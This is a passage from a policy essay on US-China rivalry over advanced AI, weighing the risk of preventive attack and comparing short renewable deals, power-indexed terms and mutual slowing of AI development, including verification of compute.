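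Rendall and colleagues give practical reasons why an attack is unlikely. Superintelligent AI does not exist, so policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and an attack on its data centres would mean war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, however. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might accept a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

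Chinese leaders' disbelief is unreliable protection because it could end suddenly. If they changed their minds only after a dramatic demonstration, they would have little time to test American promises. The best time to arrange measures of restraint is therefore before most officials think they are necessary, although officials then have the least reason to give anything up for them.

### Agreements that settle less

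If neither government will make today's terms permanent, they can still reach a more limited agreement. Nobody has tested any of the table's three kinds of agreement in an AI rivalry, so the comparison is based on the bargaining model and the older cases.

| Agreement | Do the terms follow shifts in power? | Does it slow the shifts? | What the governments would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short renewable deals | At each renewal | No | The items in the deal |
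| Terms tied to measured power | Automatically | No, and it may speed them up | An agreed measure of power |
| Mutual slowing of AI | Only if they are renegotiated | Yes | AI development and compute in both countries |

Short renewable deals are the easiest to reach because neither side has to give up its hopes for the future. In the model, if the terms match the present balance of power, the state that is gaining has no reason to fight until the balance has moved by more than its cost of war. With a shift of 0.02 a year, that takes two and a half years if the cost is 0.05 and seven and a half if it is 0.15. A deal could therefore run for a year or two without much danger, barring a sudden jump. A clause that reopened talks after a major AI breakthrough would reduce the danger from such a jump.

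Deals as short as the two-month suspension of China's minerals ban give each side frequent chances to use its leverage and give companies little reason to invest based on them. They also can't satisfy two governments that both expect to decline. Other countries can block such deals, as China did in 1941, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would all care about a deal on chips.

Two governments that each expect to gain relative power could sign a long agreement without agreeing on a forecast if its terms followed an agreed measure of power. Each could sign believing that the measure would later move in its favour, and one of them would be disappointed.

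The two governments would struggle to agree on how to measure power, since they disagree about how much AI and economic power matter. It would be easier to tie each issue to its own indicator, such as tariff cuts to the trade balance. AI would still be hard to measure, since even estimates of China's compute vary widely. An agreement that rewards growing power gives both sides another reason to race.

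Mutual slowing would do the most to lower the risk of preventive attack. In an earlier example, China attacked because its share was about to fall from 0.50 to 0.30 in one period. If the same fall takes two periods, the condition for an attack no longer holds. More time would also help researchers make AI safer, which matters to both countries. Rendall and colleagues urge Washington to pursue safety both alone and with others.

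Which country loses by slowing AI development depends on what keeps China behind. If Chinese labs need a fixed number of months to copy American advances, the American lead is worth less when progress is slower. If both countries slowed at the same time and by the same proportion, the ratio between their capabilities would stay the same. Washington would prefer the second case, but distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones, makes the first more likely.

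Verification would be much harder than for minerals. Patell and Guest note that to rule out hidden AI systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute inside the United States. They would have to do the same in China and in the foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. Amodei's argument would permit the United States to slow down alone for about six months. A verified agreement could allow a longer slowdown, but during the first months both countries would rely on untested inspections.

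China might not give up much by promising to slow down at the frontier of AI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and its plans put more weight on spreading AI through industry. If so, Washington could reasonably ask for something else as well, such as a long guarantee of mineral supplies.
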